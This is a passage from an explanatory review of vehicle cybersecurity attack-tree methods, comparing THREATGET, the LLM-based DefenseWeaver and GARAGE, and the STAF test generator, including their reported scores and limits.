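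Attack trees contain no loops. The software that Yang and colleagues developed also removes loops from its attack paths because, they argue, returning to a component the attacker already controls adds nothing. That is reasonable for an attacker moving through a computer network, but not for driving, where perception affects the vehicle's motion and the motion affects perception.

The usual reply is to test whole approaches in a simulator or on a track, and to use the tree only to organise the results. Such tests can reveal effects that nobody could work out from a tree, as the simulated overtaking tests by Roberts and colleagues did. But each value holds only for the speeds and traffic tested, so a vehicle that drives both in cities and on motorways may need several values for the same leaf.

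### Generating attack paths from the vehicle's design

Software can search a model of the vehicle for attack paths more thoroughly than a person. Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022), in *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, describe a method that uses a tool called THREATGET:

1. The analyst draws the vehicle's components and the wired and wireless data links between them, marks the assets, and records properties such as whether a component checks who sent a message.
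2. The analyst turns security guidelines into weakness patterns by negating them. "Every computer must check who sent a message" becomes "a computer that does not check who sent a message".
3. For each pattern, the analyst notes what the attacker must already control. To exploit the missing check, for example, the attacker needs access to the vehicle's Wi-Fi.
4. The analyst builds a small tree for each asset and entry point, then joins the trees wherever one attack requires another.
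5. Each path through the joined tree becomes a rule, with ratings for feasibility and impact.
6. THREATGET searches the vehicle model for components that match the rules and assigns risk values.

In the paper's small example, a computer is connected to Wi-Fi, a lidar and a satellite receiver. The Wi-Fi has three possible weaknesses, each of which lets an attacker exploit the missing check on messages. The lidar and the receiver have one weakness each, which an attacker can combine with the computer's failure to check sensor data. This gives 3 + 2 = 5 attack paths.

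The number of paths grows quickly in a real system. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the method to SPIDER, a mobile robot for testing driving software. Its wireless connections had eight possible weaknesses and its gateway five, which makes 8 × 5 = 40 paths to the gateway. They count 200 paths to the main controller, but this seems too high. An attacker can reach one of the controller's weaknesses through either the gateway or the sensors, which gives 40 + 2 = 42 paths, but they count 80. Adding the 120 paths to the other three weaknesses, the total should be 162.

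Analysts can reuse the patterns for other vehicles and rerun the search when the design changes. But the search ignores the order of the steps between the start and end of a path, so a person has to check that each path makes sense.

The method can find only attacks that the model can represent. A printed patch on the broken-down car sends no data to the vehicle, so a model that contains only data links has no path from the patch to the camera. For the braking tree, such a model could produce {N, P} and {N, B} but would omit the patch that achieves H1 and the sticker that achieves L. Ebrahimi and colleagues include the lidar, but their pattern checks only whether the vehicle has more than one lidar. Two lidars would pass this check even if the same object evaded both. Their case study covers only remote attacks through the network.

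An analyst can define new types of component and link in THREATGET, so the model could include "objects on the road" and a link for the light that reaches the camera. The analyst could then write a weakness pattern such as "the vehicle does not check the camera's detections against a different kind of sensor". But someone has to think of the link and the pattern, so the objection about completeness still applies.

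### Trees drawn by a language model

Yang and colleagues' system, DefenseWeaver, uses a language model instead of the fixed library of patterns. It carries out a function-level TARA, which examines a particular component or function in detail, including its chips, software versions and connectors.

The user supplies the design and a threat scenario, which names the attacker's target and possible entry points. The software finds every route from the entry points to the target and divides the routes into pieces, each centred on one component. GPT-4 then works in three roles. The first writes a small tree for each piece, the second joins these trees and requests a new version of any that don't fit, and the third rates the steps using the standard's five factors for attack effort. The team trained GPT-4 for the first role on examples from 116 threat scenarios that experts had checked. For the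 ratings, the software looks up similar past attacks.

The team used DefenseWeaver in four security projects on real cars and reports that testers confirmed 11 attack paths. In two of these, the testers connected to a chip but could not read its protected software, so at most nine were complete attacks. The manufacturers and suppliers have fixed the problems.

The seven experts also scored DefenseWeaver's trees and one another's, on a scale from 1 to 4:

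| | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Level of detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Match with the system's design | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Average time per tree | 0.43 minutes | 36.12 minutes |

The large differences in the detail and match scores come partly from the scoring rules. A tree got full marks for detail if it included examples such as a specific known flaw, and full marks for match if it used 80% of the information in the system model. Software that reads the whole model has an advantage on both. The scores for logical soundness, which matter more for judging whether an attack would work, were close. Nobody counted the real attacks that each tree missed, so the comparison doesn't show which trees were more complete.

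The ratings also need checking. DefenseWeaver rates an attack by its hardest step, so it would give {H1, H2} 18 points instead of 20 because it doesn't count the need for experts in two different fields. That two-point difference is enough to raise the risk value from 4 to 5.

None of the four car projects involved cameras, lidar or driving decisions. But in a separate study of a drone, DefenseWeaver identified forged satellite signals and electromagnetic interference with a motion sensor as possible attacks, so a language model can identify attacks that don't come through a data link. Researchers had already published both attacks.

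According to Yang and colleagues, the car maker Xiaomi and the supplier UAES use DefenseWeaver, which has generated more than 8,200 trees. At that scale, a mistake in the rating rule could affect many vehicles.

### Can a language model work out an attack on an unfamiliar vehicle?

*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can apply knowledge about some vehicles to others. Its system collects information from 12,786 recorded software vulnerabilities and 140 documents about vehicle security incidents. Given a description of a new vehicle, the system retrieves related material and uses a language model to generate an attack graph.

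The team chose four published attacks, on cars from Jeep, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and BMW. Before each test, they removed the material about that attack and hid the car's name. Eight language models attempted each case ten times, for a total of 320 runs. A separate language model run then compared the results with reference attacks that three experts had prepared. In the main score, nominally out of 100, a broken step cancelled credit for every later step. The three proprietary models averaged 59.0, and the five models with downloadable weights averaged 39.2.

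The models at least partly identified the attacker's entry point 95% of the time and the final effect on the vehicle 98.8% of the time, but the way the attacker runs code on the target only 15% of the time. Entry points and effects are similar in many cars, but the steps between them depend on each manufacturer's software. An analyst needs those steps to rate an attack's feasibility, so Pi and colleagues leave that rating to experts.

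Invented elements, such as vulnerability numbers that do not exist, appeared in 76.9% of the generated graphs. The lowest rate for any model was 52.5%. An invented step could make an attack look easier than it is, and a reviewer who trusts the rest of the graph may not notice.

The database made no measurable difference to the scores, which averaged 46.6 with it and 47.8 without it. All four attacks are public, so the models may have learned about them in training and recognised them even without the car's name. The results are therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar vehicles than the test design suggests. The database could still help a reviewer trace a step to its source, but Pi and colleagues have not yet measured how many steps it supports. Newer models have replaced those in the test and may make fewer mistakes.

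### From a tree to security tests

A safety case needs tests of the attacks in its tree, and writing these by hand is slow. *STAF* (Khule, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn an existing tree into test programs. It extracts the threats from the tree, looks up documents and earlier tests, and writes new tests. It then reviews them and rewrites weak ones up to four times.

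The team tried this on a tree for an electric vehicle's battery management system. GPT-4.1 alone produced 9 tests. With STAF it produced 60, or 22 after the team removed duplicates. The average quality score rose from 7.17 to 9.11 out of 10, based on only three tests for each version. With a different model, DeepSeek-V3, none of the STAF tests that the team scored could run without changes, because they contained placeholders instead of working code. Khule and colleagues do not report that the tests found any weaknesses in the battery system.

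STAF leaves out physical attacks because it is designed for fully automated testing. It could therefore help with leaf B, suppressing the brake command, but someone would have to design the track tests for H1 and H2. A test of a threat that is missing from the tree earns no marks for alignment, so tests written to this standard are unlikely to reveal an attack that the analyst forgot, though they can show that a listed attack fails.

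All four systems still depend on people:

| System | What it produces | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| THREATGET | Attack paths that match the vehicle model | Draw the model, write the weakness patterns and rate the paths |
| DefenseWeaver | Trees and risk values | Supply the design and threat scenarios, correct the results and test the attacks |
| GARAGE | Attack graphs | Describe the vehicle, remove invented steps and judge feasibility |
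| STAF | Test programs | Add missing details such as message identifiers, and repair tests that do not run |

DefenseWeaver generates a tree in 0.43 minutes, but that figure excludes an expert's review. If the review takes longer than the 36 minutes an expert needs to draw a tree, the software saves no time on that tree, although it may still suggest an attack the expert would have missed.
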